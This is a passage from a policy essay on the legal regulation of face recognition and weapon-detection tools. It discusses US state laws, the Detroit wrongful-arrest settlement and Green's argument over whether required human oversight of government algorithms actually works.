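It is also uncertain how far the law will extend beyond facial recognition. The government's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* asked whether to include tools that recognise objects. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, argued that the law should regulate activities, including remote weapon detection, instead of listing technologies that will soon be out of date. They proposed that high-risk uses should require advance permission from an independent regulator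 and use only technology that is already certified. They also wanted the rules to bind private organisations doing similar work, because a shop's mistake can be as intrusive as a police officer's.

### American rules

In the United States, the rules vary widely by state and city. Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition required "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, by trained people with the authority to change them. It also required agencies to test the software in operational conditions before using it. Maryland's 2024 law barred police from treating a match as the sole basis for probable cause and called for additional, independently obtained evidence.

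Detroit accepted a stricter rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face match. The police agreed not to arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up, since such a line-up may add little evidence. The federal ruling in Osorio's case in Kentucky supports a similar conclusion.

Corroboration rules can prevent a bad arrest even when the reviewer has made a mistake, which is a major advantage over a second review of the same face. They protect less against a search or an armed stop at a school, because these can happen before an arrest.

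In 2025 the Maryland General Assembly ordered a study of weapon detection in schools. It told the Maryland Center for School Safety to request any available assessment of each technology's effectiveness and bias, but that doesn't require anyone to do one where none exists. The center's interim report states that every alert requires human verification but sets no standard for its accuracy. Operators' initial training lasted between an hour and a day.

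### Green's objection to oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that requiring people to oversee an algorithm can do harm if they can't reliably correct its mistakes. The requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because a person will check it, and the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the check fails.

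Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. He calls this institutional oversight because the main safeguard is the decision to adopt the tool, rather than a reviewer's alertness months later.

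In reply, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the worry about legitimising imperfect systems but treats effectiveness as something an agency can work towards. It takes the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and describes an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Whether a person can fill that role depends on the technical design, the person and the working environment. A reviewer with 12 seconds and no power to stop a response would presumably fail because of the working environment, which the agency could fix by redesigning the job.

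This reply is compatible with most of Green's proposal. The Allegheny and Colorado results show that people can add something to a score, so he would be wrong to conclude that oversight always fails. They also show that researchers can gather the kind of evidence he asks for. If an agency thinks its reviewers are more like the Colorado teams than the judges who were mostly wrong when they overruled an algorithm, it should be able to show why.

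A harder objection is that proof in advance may be impossible. The selective-labels problem hides many outcomes in bail and child protection, and reviewers may behave differently in a test than after a year of false alarms. Agencies also rarely have to prove that their existing practice works. Under a strict version of Green's rule, a county might keep an unaided process that harms more children than an aided one would, because nobody has yet shown that the aided one is better. A limited trial with a fixed end date would avoid much of this problem, provided the agency stops if the results are poor.

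Voters and councillors can approve an inaccurate system because it sounds reassuring. Democratic approval is still valuable for questions that no experiment can settle, such as how many needless searches a town will accept for each gun found.

Green's standard is practical for the school system with 2,000 alerts. The district could run the detector on a few cameras for a term, sending alerts only to trained reviewers, who could still call for help if they saw a real gun. It could run hidden tests with replica guns throughout, publish the error rates and let the school board vote on whether to continue. A term would be long enough to discover that reviewers cancel the alerts for one in seven replica guns, though too short to show whether the detector prevents shootings.
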